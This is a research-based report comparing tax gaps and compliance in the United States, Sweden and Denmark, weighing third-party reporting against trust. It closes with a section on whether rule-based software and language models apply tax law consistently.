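| Not paid on time by people who did not file on time | 63 | 9% |
| **Gross gap** | **696** | **100%** |
| Later recovered through late payment and enforcement | 90 | |
| **Net gap** | **606** | |

The individual income tax accounted for $514 billion of the gross gap, employment taxes for $127 billion, the corporate tax for $50 billion and the estate tax for $5 billion. After late payments and enforcement, the IRS expected to end up with 86.9 per cent of the tax owed.

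Most of the understated tax comes from income that only the taxpayer reports. Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that employees report 99 per cent of their wages and salaries accurately. But people misreport about 55 per cent of income for which the IRS receives little or no outside information, such as rents, royalties and the profits of some sole proprietors and farmers. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, says sole proprietors such as tradespeople and gig workers understate their taxes by about $80 billion a year.

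The IRS described the 85 per cent rate as steady and concluded that the gap had grown in dollars because the economy had grown, with no change in taxpayers' behaviour. The projections are weak evidence that behaviour did not change, because they apply the behaviour that auditors found in returns for 2014 to 2016 to the incomes of 2022. They would not show a later change, such as painters starting to hide more of their cash in 2019.

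New tax gap estimates were due in the autumn of 2025. The IRS still listed them as delayed in 2026, and Bisignano told Congress that the agency was reviewing how much of the gap was "addressable". Johnson, who set up a research programme at the IRS, accepts that a review may be worthwhile but argues that it should not delay the regular estimates, which would provide a baseline for judging the new tax law and the staff cuts. The estimates had still not appeared on 17 November 2026, when EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reported that the economist Paul Krugman had complained about the delay. The latest official estimate of American compliance therefore covers a year before the cuts and uses audits of returns that are now about ten years old.

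### Sweden's separate gaps

Skatteverket publishes a tax gap for each tax, which is the difference between the tax it would have assessed if everyone had reported correctly and the tax it did assess after its own checks. The figures are annual averages for 2020 to 2022 unless the table gives another year.

| Swedish tax | Gap, billion kronor | Gap as share of assessed tax |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax on labour income | 11.1 | 1.2% |
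| Personal income tax on capital income | 7.8 | 7.1% |
| Employers' social contributions | 4.7 | 0.9% |
| Self-employed people's social contributions | 3.3 | 31.5% |
| Corporate income tax | 2.9 | 3.3% |
| VAT (2023) | 29.0 | 5.2% |
| Excise duties and congestion tax (2024) | 1.1 | 3.0% |
| Refunds of excise duties | 0.3 | 1.7% |
| Payroll tax on employees' pensions | −0.3 | −0.7% |

The 1.2 per cent gap for labour income combines very different groups. The gap is 0.6 per cent of the tax on pay and benefits, but 18.7 per cent for the profits of self-employed people, which count as labour income in Sweden. Incorrect deductions by employees, mostly for commuting, make up the rest of the gap.

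The tax gap on employees' pay is 2.7 per cent of the tax on that pay in small and medium-sized companies, 0.07 per cent in large ones and 0.01 per cent in the public sector. Many of the errors involve benefits, such as an owner's private use of the company's property.

The largest relative gap is in self-employed people's contributions. It arises mainly when they record private spending as business expenses, which was also the most common error in the Danish audits. Skatteverket attributes this to ignorance of the rules and a belief that nobody will check. The gap is small in kronor because the self-employed pay so little of the total.

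Errors on capital income come mostly from transactions that taxpayers have to calculate themselves. People who sold a flat in a housing cooperative wrongly claimed more than half of the tax value of their deductions. For cryptocurrency, Skatteverket compared what Swedes declared in 2021 with records from a selection of foreign exchanges, and estimated that about 90 per cent of the tax due had gone undeclared. The agency sees little room for error in ordinary Swedish bank interest, which banks report.

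A tax gap can also be negative. In its audits of large companies, Skatteverket found a few large overpayments of payroll tax on pensions. Correcting them pushed the whole estimate below zero, and without them the gap would be 0.04 per cent. Shareholders also make mistakes in both directions, and about 30 per cent of the corrections to their returns were in their favour. Since overpayments cancel out underpayments, a small gap does not prove that people fill in their returns accurately.

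### What Denmark does not publish

In 2005, Denmark became the second EU country to set up a team to estimate its tax gap. The agency uses random audits and several other methods to estimate gaps in personal and corporate income tax, but it does not publish the results. It also withdrew from a European project on measuring tax gaps in April 2024. The Danish business audits described earlier cannot replace these estimates, because they count firms rather than the amount of unpaid tax.

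Outsiders have filled in part of the picture, and the European Commission collected their estimates in December 2025.

| Danish measure | Estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| VAT gap, 2023 | Almost 9% of VAT due, or about 25 billion kroner | European Commission |
| Corporate income tax gap, 2017 | About 2% of revenue collected | European Commission |
| Personal income tax gap | Estimated but unpublished | Danish tax agency |
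| Tax lost to undeclared work | 13.7 billion kroner a year, about 1% of all tax revenue | Rockwool Foundation |
| Shadow economy, 2022 | 9.7% of GDP, down from 17.4% in 2003 | Study for the European Parliament |

The corporate tax gap is the lowest among the 23 EU countries with an estimate, which average 10.9 per cent. The Commission's method uses national accounts and misses profits that companies shift abroad, so it measures only part of the tax a large company might avoid.

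Denmark's VAT gap was only slightly below the EU average of 9.5 per cent, although the country has the simplest VAT rates in the Union and files everything electronically. The gap has risen since 2020, and the Commission suggests that more mistakes in VAT returns might be the reason. A single rate prevents errors about which rate applies, but it does not help detect sales that sellers never recorded.

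About one in five Danes did some undeclared work in 2017, and the same share did in 2021. The most common kind was an exchange of favours, such as fixing a neighbour's roof in return for help with a car, followed by work for cash. Self-employed people supplied 62.8 per cent of Denmark's undeclared labour, compared with 36.3 per cent in the EU as a whole. The self-employed make up a larger share of undeclared work when employers hide very few wages, so the higher Danish figure does not show that self-employed Danes cheat more than those elsewhere.

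### Why the totals can't be compared

The US and Swedish tax agencies would report different figures for the same person, so comparing America's 15 per cent with Sweden's 1.2 per cent does not establish that Americans evade more than ten times as much.

Suppose a painter owes 100,000 in tax and files a return on time that shows 80,000. The US gross gap is 20,000, or 20 per cent of the tax he owes. If an auditor then finds half of the missing amount, the US gross gap stays at 20 per cent because he did not pay that half voluntarily. Sweden counts only the 10,000 still missing after the audit and divides it by the 90,000 now assessed, which gives 11 per cent.

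If the painter instead reports the full 100,000 but pays the tax a year late, the American gross gap is 100 per cent and the Swedish gap is zero. The Swedish gap also excludes assessed tax that is never paid. Skatteverket reports those losses separately and says most come from businesses that go bankrupt. More audits would therefore lower the Swedish figure even if taxpayers became no more honest, but would lower the American gross figure only if people changed what they reported or how much they paid on time.

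The American total can be brought closer to the Swedish definition by subtracting the $94 billion that people reported but paid late or never, which leaves a gap of $602 billion. Sweden would also subtract money recovered through audits and other checks. This makes up some of the $90 billion recovered later in the US, but the IRS does not separate it from ordinary late payments, so the adjusted gap is somewhere between $512 billion and $602 billion. Total tax owed is about $4.6 trillion, so the gap is roughly 12.5 to 15 per cent of the tax assessed (tax owed minus the gap).

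Sweden has no total to compare with the American figure. Skatteverket refuses to add its estimates together because they come from different methods and years and cover different parts of the economy. The groups it checked account for about 95 per cent of income tax on labour but only about 51 per cent of corporate tax, and the checks left out banks and foreign companies, among others. Sweden's largest gap in kronor is in VAT, and the American figure includes no such consumption tax.

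Even the two Nordic VAT gaps are defined differently. The Commission's 9 per cent for Denmark includes tax lost when firms go bankrupt and is a share of the VAT that should have been collected. Sweden's 5.2 per cent excludes unpaid assessments and is a share of the VAT assessed.

All these measures miss some evasion. Skatteverket's income-tax estimates cover what its auditors could find, plus an allowance for what they probably overlooked, but mostly leave out untraceable cash work. In a separate study of its audits from 2017 to 2022, Skatteverket put undeclared labour income at 97 billion kronor a year, about 5 per cent of all income from work. That is much more than the 1.2 per cent tax gap suggests, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because the agency did not calculate how much tax was lost on the undeclared income.

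The IRS also adds an allowance for errors that its auditors miss. GAO complains that the agency does not know whether this makes the estimate too high or too low. The IRS leaves out tax on illegal activities, on the grounds that the government wants to eliminate them rather than tax them. It also does not yet have good data on digital assets, and the 90 per cent gap that Sweden found in cryptocurrency suggests that this could matter.

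### What can still be compared

Comparisons within each country are safer, because each agency mostly uses one definition of the tax gap for all its taxpayers. In both Sweden and the United States, the gap is very small for income that an employer reports and large for income that only the taxpayer reports.

| Type of income | United States: share of income misreported | Sweden: missing tax as share of assessed tax |
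|---|---|---|
| Pay from an employer | About 1% | 0.6% |
| Profits and other self-reported income | About 55% | 18.7% (self-employed profits only) |

The Danish figures on undeclared work are consistent with this. Skatteverket adds that self-reported figures can be reliable if they can be checked against something else, such as receipts, a register of the staff on site or a driver's log.

The threefold gap in the self-employed rows is not a reliable measure of the difference in honesty between American and Swedish painters, because the American category includes rents, royalties and farm income, and the two columns measure different things. The Swedish figure of 18.7 per cent of assessed tax converts to about 16 per cent of the tax owed, but it is still measured after checks and misses most untraceable cash. The true difference could be large or fairly small.

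The comparison is clearer for nurses. Sweden's 0.6 per cent is close to America's 1 per cent, although the Swedish tax agency fills in the return and American employees must do it themselves. Pre-filling evidently saves Swedish nurses a good deal of work, but there is no sign in the national figures that it makes them much more honest about their wages. American employers already report their employees' pay, so a pre-filled form would have little to correct. The next section covers whether information like this also explains the rest of the Nordic record, or whether trust does.

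### Trust in the tax agency

Most Swedes have confidence in Skatteverket. Persson (2026), in *Skatteverkets årliga attitydundersökning 2025*, reports the agency's own survey, sent to 3,000 people aged 18 to 79 between August and October 2025. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 5 with the statement "I have confidence in the way Skatteverket carries out its task" (translated from Swedish), and 82 per cent of those with an opinion chose 4 or 5. The figure has stayed near 80 per cent since 2019.

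Other answers were similar. Some 84 per cent trusted how the agency handled their information, and 91 per cent felt a moral responsibility to follow the tax rules. Only 4 per cent thought it was acceptable to work without declaring the income. Trust in public authorities in general was lower, at 68 per cent.

The response rate was 40 per cent. Only 17 per cent of people under 30 replied, compared with 68 per cent of those in their seventies. Persson weighted the answers by age and sex, which corrects for the missing young people but not for any difference in trust between those who reply and others of the same age. If 82 per cent of the people who answered trusted the agency but only 60 per cent of those who did not, the true figure would be

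0.40 × 82 + 0.60 × 60 ≈ 69 per cent.

That would still be high. People who distrust the tax agency may be especially unwilling to answer a questionnaire with its name on it, though nobody knows how many such people there are.

American surveys use different questions. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, regularly asks how much of the time people think they can trust the government in Washington to do what is right. In September 2025, 17 per cent answered "just about always" or "most of the time". Pew surveys a standing panel, and only around 3 per cent of the people it originally approached answer a typical survey. Pew also asks whether people view individual agencies favourably, and the IRS has tended to receive more unfavourable answers than favourable ones.

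The gap between 82 and 17 per cent exaggerates the difference between the countries. Americans asked about "the government in Washington" probably think of the president and Congress, while the Swedish question is about whether an agency does its job. The 68 per cent who trust Swedish authorities in general are a slightly closer match, but that question also leaves out elected politicians. The comparison supports only the broad conclusion that Swedes trust their tax agency much more than Americans trust their federal government.

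Swedish respondents say their own dealings with the tax agency, Skatteverket, influence their trust in it most. About 72 per cent call these dealings very important, twice the share who say the same about the experiences of friends, family and colleagues. If Americans form their opinions in the same way, longer phone waits could affect their trust in the IRS more than government announcements do.

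The way the IRS treats taxpayers' data could also reduce compliance. A federal judge ruled that the agency had broken the law about 42,695 times when it shared roughly 47,000 taxpayer records with the Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law. An immigrant who hears of this may conclude that filing an honest return puts his family at risk. If he doesn't file, he would count as non-compliant even if he had been willing to pay the tax.

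## Does trust or information reporting explain Nordic tax compliance?

The Nordic countries have trusted tax agencies and unusually complete reporting by employers and banks, so their high compliance could come from either. Danes, Swedes and Norwegians may be willing to pay because they think the state is fair and expect their neighbours to pay too, or they may have little opportunity to cheat because the agency already knows what they earned.

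The two explanations predict different behaviour from the same person. If a Danish nurse who plays the piano at weddings for cash pays tax because she trusts the state, she should declare the wedding fees about as faithfully as her salary. If she pays because the hospital reports her salary, she will probably leave many of the fees off her return. If trust matters most, people should also evade more when they lose faith in the tax agency, and the design of the tax return should make little difference. Both explanations could be partly right, for example if reporting determines whether she pays tax on her salary and her conscience determines whether she declares the fees.

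### The Danish audit experiment

The most direct test comes from Denmark. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. The tax agency thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and left the rest unaudited. The following year it sent randomly chosen people in both halves a letter threatening an audit. Some letters said that an audit was certain, and others said that the agency would audit half of the recipients.

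The audits found that people evaded tax on 2.2 per cent of their income overall, according to *How Can Scandinavians Tax So Much?* (Kleven, 2014). Employers, banks and other third parties reported about 95 per cent of all income, and evasion on that part was close to zero. Nearly all the evasion therefore came from the remaining 5 per cent, which suggests that Danes left out roughly two-fifths (2.2 divided by 5) of the income that no third party reported.

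The threat letters and the earlier audits both led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither changed how much they declared of the income that third parties reported. Someone who already declared everything out of a sense of duty would have had nothing to add when the letter came, so at least some Danes had been underreporting their income.

Kleven and colleagues concluded that evasion in Denmark is low mainly because most people can't get away with it, not because they are unwilling to try. Having income that no third party reported to the tax authority predicted evasion much better than social characteristics such as church membership did.

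Willingness to comply may still matter for self-reported income. According to Kleven, people who had only self-reported income and evaded some tax left about half of that income undeclared, rather than all of it. Kleven offers two possible reasons. Card payments and bank transfers leave records that an auditor could find, so hiding that income is risky. People may also feel a duty to obey the law or pay a fair share. The audits cannot separate these reasons, and they probably missed some untraceable cash, which would make the true undeclared share higher.

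### What else distinguishes Scandinavia?

Scandinavian governments collect far more tax than third-party reporting alone would predict. Kleven compared countries by their share of self-employed workers, a rough measure of how much income no third party reports. Countries with fewer self-employed workers collect more tax as a share of GDP. Denmark, Norway and Sweden have few, but they collect much more than other countries with similar shares. When Kleven also counted employees who can easily do jobs for cash outside their firm, such as hairdressers and carpenters, the Scandinavian countries moved closer to the general pattern but still collected more than it predicted.

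Two other policies help. Scandinavian taxes have a broad base, meaning that they cover most income and allow few deductions, so people have fewer legal ways to reduce their tax. Economists measure how much people respond to tax rates with the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage by which declared income rises when the share that people keep after tax rises by 1 per cent. Recent Danish estimates range from 0.05 to 0.15, compared with about 0.4 to 0.5 in the most-cited American studies. If a government raises a tax rate from 50 to 55 per cent, people keep 10 per cent less of each extra krone. Declared income then falls by about 1 per cent if the elasticity is 0.1, or about 4.5 per cent if it is 0.45. Having fewer deductions also gives people fewer chances to make false claims, and Swedish commuters often claim deductions incorrectly.

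The other policy is spending on child care, care for the elderly and transport, which makes it easier to work. A typical Dane who took a job in 2009 lost about 87 per cent of the earnings to taxes and reduced benefits, while an American lost about 37 per cent. Cheap child care makes a job more worthwhile than those figures suggest. This helps to explain why Scandinavians work so much despite high taxes, but it does little to explain why they declare what they earn.

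Kleven also compared tax revenue with measures of trust and other social attitudes across countries, and found striking correlations that fit the idea that Scandinavians are more socially motivated. He doubts that these correlations can establish cause and effect, since high trust could equally result from good economic outcomes or from the institutions that produced those outcomes.

### Why would an employer report honestly?

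Third-party reporting works only if the third party reports truthfully, but an employer and an employee can both gain by hiding wages. Suppose a builder pays a carpenter 1,000 off the books and they avoid 400 in tax on the wage. The builder can no longer deduct the wage from the firm's profit, which adds 220 to the firm's tax bill if the company tax rate is 22 per cent. That leaves a gain of 180 for the two to share.

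Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2012), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, argue that such deals fall apart in large firms. A large firm needs accurate accounts to function, and many employees see them. Any one of them could expose the firm, perhaps after a quarrel with a manager or by showing an inspector the real books by mistake. If each employee has a 1 per cent chance of doing so and they act independently, the chance that at least one of n employees exposes the firm is

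1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This is about 5 per cent for a firm with five employees and over 99 per cent for a firm with 500. Sweden's tax gap on employees' pay fits this account, since it is far smaller in large companies than in small ones.

Cui (2017), a tax lawyer, argues in *Taxation without Information* that economists have greatly overrated third-party reporting. Governments use it mainly for wages, interest and dividends. Firms calculate their own corporate tax and VAT without anyone else reporting their figures, and in the United States corporate, sales and property taxes together bring in about 36 per cent of government revenue. Even taxes on wages do not strictly need third-party reporting. In some European countries employers withhold the final amount of tax and the employee files nothing. A government could also charge the tax to the employer directly, as the US already does with half of its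 social security contributions. The employer would do the same calculations and send the same money, but there would legally be no third party.

Cui thinks firms pay and withhold taxes for the same reasons they generally follow other laws. People can cooperate in a large business only because a legal system supports them, and obeying tax law is part of running such a business. Cui points out that governments regulated factories and workplaces well before they asked employers to report wages.

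Cui's strongest objection is that comparing wages with self-employment income does not isolate the effect of reporting, because the two differ in many other ways. Wages leave a paper trail, usually have tax withheld and often come from large firms. In the Danish experiment, Kleven and colleagues found that employer size still affected evasion after they allowed for reporting and the likelihood of an audit. A better test would change one part of the system while the income and the people who pay it stay the same, as Sweden did with its wealth tax.

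### Sweden's wealth tax and the empty box

Sweden taxed wealth until 2007. In the 1990s, about the richest tenth of families owed the tax, which was 1.5 per cent of their wealth above a threshold. The government changed how it collected wealth figures three times between 1986 and 1997. Saez and Seim (2025), in *Wealth Tax Enforcement in Sweden*, used tax records for the whole population to see how many families declared wealth above the threshold after each change.

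| Period | Who had to state their wealth | What the agency received from others | Change in families declaring taxable wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1985 | Everyone | Property values | Starting point |
| 1986–1993 | Everyone | Also bank balances, bonds and numbers of shares | About 9% more between the threshold and twice the threshold |
| 1994–1996 | Only families above the threshold | The same | About half as many just above the threshold |
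| 1997–1999 | Only families above the threshold, with returns pre-filled | Also debts | About twice as many just above the threshold |

The 1994 reform is the clearest test. Until then, everyone who filed a return had to report their wealth, even if they had too little to owe wealth tax. From 1994, only families above the threshold of 800,000 kronor had to do so. Families who owed the tax still had to declare, so the change should not have affected them. Yet the number of families declaring wealth just above the threshold immediately fell by about half. The number declaring between one and two times the threshold fell by a third, and the total number of wealth taxpayers fell by 22 per cent. The number declaring more than twice the threshold barely changed.

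The wealth that banks and the property register reported to the agency had the same distribution before and after the reform, so the Swedish families still had the money but had stopped declaring it.

In 1997 the agency began filling in the wealth figure itself for families whose reported wealth exceeded the threshold, by then 900,000 kronor. The number of taxpayers just above it doubled, and the total rose by about 20 per cent. Again, the wealth reported by third parties hardly changed.

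A couple who owned 1,000,000 kronor in 1993, for example, could escape the tax only by reporting a smaller figure that they knew was false. In 1994 they could leave the box empty and save 3,000 kronor. If an official asked, they could say that they had thought they were under the limit. In 1997 their return arrived with the correct figure already filled in, so they would pay the tax unless they replaced that figure with a false one.

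Saez and Seim think that many people who are willing to omit something are reluctant to lie openly. They also considered a more innocent explanation, that families had found it a nuisance to add up their wealth. That could account for the drop in 1994, but it explains the rise in 1997 much less well, because a family that wanted to evade could still delete the figure, and those who paid were not doing so to avoid paperwork.

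The couple could also see from the pre-filled figure that the agency knew what they had. Previously, ignoring the tax had been fairly safe. Officials from the time told the researchers that Sweden did not systematically audit people whose reported wealth exceeded the threshold, especially if it was only slightly above. No bank or employer withheld the tax either. Saez and Seim therefore regard evasion by the moderately wealthy as consistent with the standard deterrence model. Families far above the threshold owed more tax and were probably more likely to attract attention.

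The 1997 reform is harder to interpret than the 1994 one because it changed more than the form. Before the reform, the agency had no reports of debts, and it knew how many shares people owned but not what they were worth. It could not calculate most families' net wealth automatically until it built the computer system that filled in the returns. Some of the rise may therefore reflect a real increase in the agency's ability to catch misreporting, though Saez and Seim found little sign that families had been exaggerating their debts.

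Bank reporting itself, which began in 1986, had only a small effect. Shares rose by 51 per cent that year, which pushed many families over the threshold anyway. The researchers therefore used 1988, when shares rose by 52 per cent, to estimate what would have happened without the new reports. They estimated that reporting raised the number of taxpayers between the threshold and twice the threshold by 8.6 per cent. This estimate is less certain than the results for 1994 and 1997, because other things may have differed between 1986 and 1988.

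The small effect could support the trust explanation. In 1985 the tax agency learned a family's bank balance only from the family, but everyone had to declare it, and the balances they declared were apparently not much lower than those they declared once banks were reporting too. Many Swedes seem to have been honest when asked directly. When they were no longer asked, a large share of those who owed a modest sum did not report their wealth. France later relaxed the reporting rules for its less wealthy wealth-tax payers and saw a smaller drop than Sweden, although French banks did not report wealth. The reforms were not identical, but the comparison does not support the idea that Swedes are unusually honest.

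Saez and Seim conclude that third-party reporting needs to be combined with another measure, such as withholding, a universal duty to file, pre-filled returns or a system that automatically compares returns with the reports. The United States uses withholding and automatic comparison for wages, which may be why American nurses declare their salaries accurately without a pre-filled form. Pre-filling matters more where those other safeguards are missing.

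### Wealth hidden abroad

For decades, the richest Scandinavians could put money in Swiss accounts that nobody reported to their own tax agencies. They lived under the same institutions as everyone else, so their behaviour helps show what happens when trust in the state stays the same and reporting disappears.

In *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2019), Annette Alstadsæter, Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman matched leaked customer lists from HSBC's Swiss bank and the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca with tax and wealth records in Denmark, Norway and Sweden. They estimated that the richest 0.01 per cent of households evaded about 25 per cent of their taxes. Random audits had found evasion of less than 5 per cent at every level of wealth, because auditors rarely discover foreign accounts. The low rate in the Danish audit experiment has the same limitation. The 25 per cent figure depends partly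 on estimates of the total wealth Scandinavians hid abroad, which the leaks do not show.

In 2013 the G20 countries backed a plan for banks to report foreigners' accounts, and by 2018 more than 100 countries, including Switzerland and the other large offshore centres, were automatically sending this information to account holders' home countries. Denmark now receives about 650,000 reports a year. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, linked these reports to the tax records of the whole Danish population and to records of money that Danes moved across borders.

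To find out whether people brought hidden money home, the researchers compared transfers from tax havens that came from the Danish recipient's own accounts with transfers from accounts belonging to someone else, such as a foreign firm paying a fee. The new rules gave nobody a reason to change the second kind. The two had moved together since 2005. In 2013, right after the new rules were announced and years before any bank sent a report, transfers from people's own accounts began to rise faster, and they ended up about 150 per cent higher relative to the others. Almost all of the increase came from the richest 1 per cent, and more than half from the richest 0.1 per cent. The recipients' declared wealth in Denmark rose by a krone for every krone they brought back, and they went on to pay more tax.

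The study accounts for all the wealth that would have stayed hidden without the new system as follows.

| What happened to the wealth | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Owners brought it back to Denmark | 40% |
| Owners kept it abroad but began to declare it | 20% |
| Owners still do not declare it, but the agency can see it | 10% |
| It remains hidden | 30% |

Boas and colleagues describe this as a 70 per cent fall in the offshore tax gap. That figure includes the 10 per cent that the agency would still have to collect through more audits, so changes in taxpayers' own behaviour account for closer to 60 per cent.

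An earlier Danish amnesty gives some idea of how many people would disclose hidden assets without that pressure. From July 2012 to July 2013, anyone who came forward could avoid criminal charges and limit the penalty to 60 per cent of the evaded tax. Only 192 people took the offer.

This evidence partly answers Cui, because compliance changed when reporting did, while the accounts, the owners and the type of income stayed the same and no employer was withholding anything. But Cui could also point out that when Danes moved money to or from accounts they owned abroad, the foreign bank sent no report in close to 30 per cent of cases. Danish officials can audit a Danish bank but have little power over one in Singapore, and the government there gains no tax by making its banks report. Reporting depends on the law behind it, much as Cui says.

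The Danish agency also does not use the foreign reports to pre-fill returns, a step that doubled the number of modest wealth taxpayers in Sweden. It cannot simply insert a figure because some reports contain errors, some people declare the income in the wrong box, and the tax rate depends on the country the income came from. It has found that sending letters to people with known foreign accounts leads more of them to declare the income.

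### Impartial officials and the tax contract

The evidence so far concerns income and wealth that people could hide. Trust could also make people accept high taxes and expect others to pay them.

The Swedish political scientist Bo Rothstein has developed the best-known version of this argument. In *Social Traps and the Problem of Trust* (2005), he describes taxation as a trap. Nearly everyone would be better off if all paid, but nobody wants to be the only one paying while others cheat and officials pocket the money. People escape the trap if they believe that most others will pay, and Rothstein thinks this belief comes largely from their dealings with officials. A driver who has to bribe a police officer learns that the officer is corrupt and that other drivers must be paying bribes too, while a driver whom officials treat according to the rules learns that they are honest and that other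 drivers probably aren't paying bribes.

Rothstein and Jan Teorell later defined good government as impartiality, meaning that an official applying a law should ignore anything about a person that the law does not mention, such as family connections or political party. This is very close to consistency, which makes Rothstein's argument one of the strongest reasons to expect equal treatment to matter for taxation.

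The argument is hard to test. Countries with impartial officials tend to have trusting citizens and high tax revenue, but the Nordic countries have had all three for a long time, and any of the three could have influenced the others. Third-party reporting could also produce the trust that Rothstein describes. A nurse who knows that the hospital deducts tax from every colleague's pay has good reason to believe that her colleagues pay, whatever she thinks of their honesty.

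In *Tax Compliance as the Result of a Psychological Tax Contract* (2007), the economists Lars Feld and Bruno Frey compare taxpaying to a contract in which citizens owe honest returns and the state owes them useful services, a say in how it spends the money and respectful treatment by tax officials. If the state keeps its side, people may pay honestly even when they get less in services than they pay in tax.

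Feld and Frey based much of this on Switzerland, where tax offices treated taxpayers with more respect in cantons with more direct democracy. That supports their view that the parts of the contract go together, but the cantons differ in many other ways. Like any account based on trust alone, the theory also has trouble explaining compliance in Scandinavia. The Danish state offers the nurse the same contract for her salary and her wedding fees, but Danes comply far better on salaries than on such fees.

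### Neighbours who can look you up

Norway's public tax records provide a test of whether social pressure affects compliance. The country has long published what each person earns and pays in tax, but for most of that time people had to visit a local office during a few weeks each year to see the lists. In some towns, local groups also printed and sold them. In 2001 newspapers put the lists online, so anyone could look up a neighbour from home without being seen.

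Erlend Bø, Joel Slemrod and Thor Thoresen studied the change in *Taxes on the Internet* (2015). They compared business owners in places where printed lists had been common with those in places where the internet greatly increased access. Reported income rose by about 3 per cent more in the second group. Business owners are the relevant group because, unlike most employees, they have income they can leave out of their tax returns.

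A 3 per cent rise is worthwhile for a measure that costs almost nothing, but it is hard to credit to trust. A painter who declared a tiny income and bought a large boat may fear that a neighbour will tell the tax office, or may only be embarrassed. In both cases the lists make cheating more visible, even in one of the most trusting countries in the world.

Publishing everyone's income has other consequences. Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians widened after 2001, presumably because people could now see where they stood. Since 2014 Norwegians have been able to find out who has looked them up, and the number of searches has fallen sharply. This protects people from idle curiosity but may also weaken the effect on the painter, although he can't know whether the one neighbour who matters will still look.

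### What the Panama leak did to trust

If trust sustains Nordic compliance, a scandal that damages trust should reduce compliance. Two such scandals happened to break while the Swedish tax agency was surveying the public. The Panama Papers, leaked from Mossack Fonseca, appeared on 3 April 2016, and the Pandora Papers, another large leak about offshore wealth, on 3 October 2021. In *Effekten av Panama- och Pandoraläckorna på förtroende, skattemoral och skatteefterlevnad*, a report from the agency, Andersson, Lindholm and Persson (2025) compared people who answered before the news with people who answered after it.

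Trust in the agency fell by about 5 per cent after the leaks. In 2016, for example, average agreement that the agency did its job well fell from 3.96 out of 5 before the Panama story to 3.84 after it. Agreement that the agency treats all taxpayers fairly fell slightly more. Trust recovered over the following years. People were no more likely after the leaks to say they would hide income or work off the books if they could get away with it.

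The Panama story also broke in the middle of the filing season, so the agency could study what people did as well as what they said. Andersson and colleagues compared commuting deductions claimed before and after the news in a random sample of 100,000 taxpayers, using the previous year to adjust for the usual differences between early and late filers. Claims after the leak were 139 kronor lower than expected, on an average of about 2,300, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error allows for a rise of at most about 30 kronor. So the leak did not noticeably make Swedes pad their commuting deductions, although these are easy to pad.

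The study is a fair test of a small shock to trust but weaker evidence about a large one. Trust fell only a little, so compliance might have barely changed even if trust were important. Trust may also have fallen for a reason other than the leak. Three days after the Panama story, Swedish media reported that a senior director at the tax agency, with the approval of the agency's head, had tried to warn a former colleague that journalists were investigating his foreign assets. The director and the head both later left their posts, the head earlier than planned. The study could not separate the effect of this scandal from that of the leak.

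They also looked at one type of deduction over a few weeks, so they could have missed, for example, a painter taking more cash jobs that summer. British councils took about ten years to recover from the poll tax, which was a much larger and more personal grievance than the leaks. Repeated scandals, or a state that did nothing about them, might wear down trust in a way that two leaks did not. The Swedish agency responded to the Panama leak with tax demands of three billion kronor and about 100 reports of suspected crimes, which may partly explain why trust returned.

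### Trust as permission to collect information

Information reporting works only if people tolerate it. Danish banks report their customers' wealth and cross-border transfers to the tax agency, and they kept reporting wealth after Denmark abolished its wealth tax in 1997. Swedes accept similar reporting, and most say they trust their tax agency with their information.

Americans have been less willing to accept such reporting. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed that banks report the total flowing into and out of each account that moved more than $600 a year, to find business income that nobody else reported. After banks and many of their customers objected that the government would be spying on them, the administration raised the threshold to $10,000, and Congress then dropped the idea. Cui notes that extending reporting beyond wages and investment income has long been difficult, for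 political as well as practical reasons.

Trust may therefore affect compliance indirectly. People who expect their tax agency to behave properly may let it collect more information, which then makes it hard to cheat. This would explain why trust correlates strongly with tax revenue across countries, while individual tax returns show only weak signs of it. The tax system could also build trust, because an agency that asks few questions and rarely gets a return wrong gives people reasons to trust it.

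Nobody has tested this directly, but trust cannot be necessary for every kind of reporting, because Americans trust their federal government very little and their employers still report almost every salary. Trust probably matters more for new or intrusive forms of reporting, where the agency has to ask for information that people are used to keeping private. If so, an agency could lose access to such information much faster than it could build the trust to ask for it. When the IRS passed taxpayers' records to the immigration authorities, it gave Americans a concrete reason to refuse the next request.

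## Do algorithms apply rules more consistently than officials?

Once a tax agency has information from employers and banks, software can use it to calculate bills, choose whom to audit and answer questions. If Rothstein is right that people learn to trust the state by dealing with impartial officials, software may have an advantage, since it can't favour relatives or lose patience. But consistency means something different for each of the three kinds of system agencies use.

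A fixed-rule program always gives the same result for the same facts, so the main doubt is whether its formula matches the law. Risk scoring often relies on machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases. Identical tax returns get identical scores, but equally honest people can face very different chances of an audit if their returns look different. A language model writes a new answer each time, so two people with the same facts may get different advice.

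### Turning a statute into code

A legislature can leave a term open for officials to interpret case by case, but a programmer has to settle its meaning in advance. Suppose a law provides a grant to the parent a child "lives with", and Maja's parents have separated. In the 40 school weeks, she sleeps four nights a week at her mother's and three at her father's. In the 12 holiday weeks, it is two nights at her mother's and five at her father's. Her registered address is her father's.

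If the program counts the nights Maja spends with each parent over the year, her mother gets the grant by 184 nights to 180. If it looks up the registered address, her father gets it. If Maja had spent two of those 184 nights at her father's, the count would be 182 each, and the programmer would need a tie-break that isn't in the law.

An official could ask who buys Maja's clothes and takes her to the doctor. Another official might weigh the answers differently, so families with the same arrangements could get different decisions. The program prevents that by applying one person's interpretation of the rule to every case, possibly without anyone noticing that it was a choice. If a court later decides that "lives with" depends on daily care, the program will have been wrong about every family for whom its test gives a different answer.

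Researchers have begun to use language models for the translation. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes turning parts of the US tax code into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, so that the same facts give the same result whoever runs the program. The model, GPT-4o, struggled to find an inconsistency in the law unless an expert guided it. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), a model converts the statute and the taxpayer's facts into a logic program, and separate software calculates the tax. The calculation is exact, but it still depends on how a person or a model has interpreted phrases such as "lives with".

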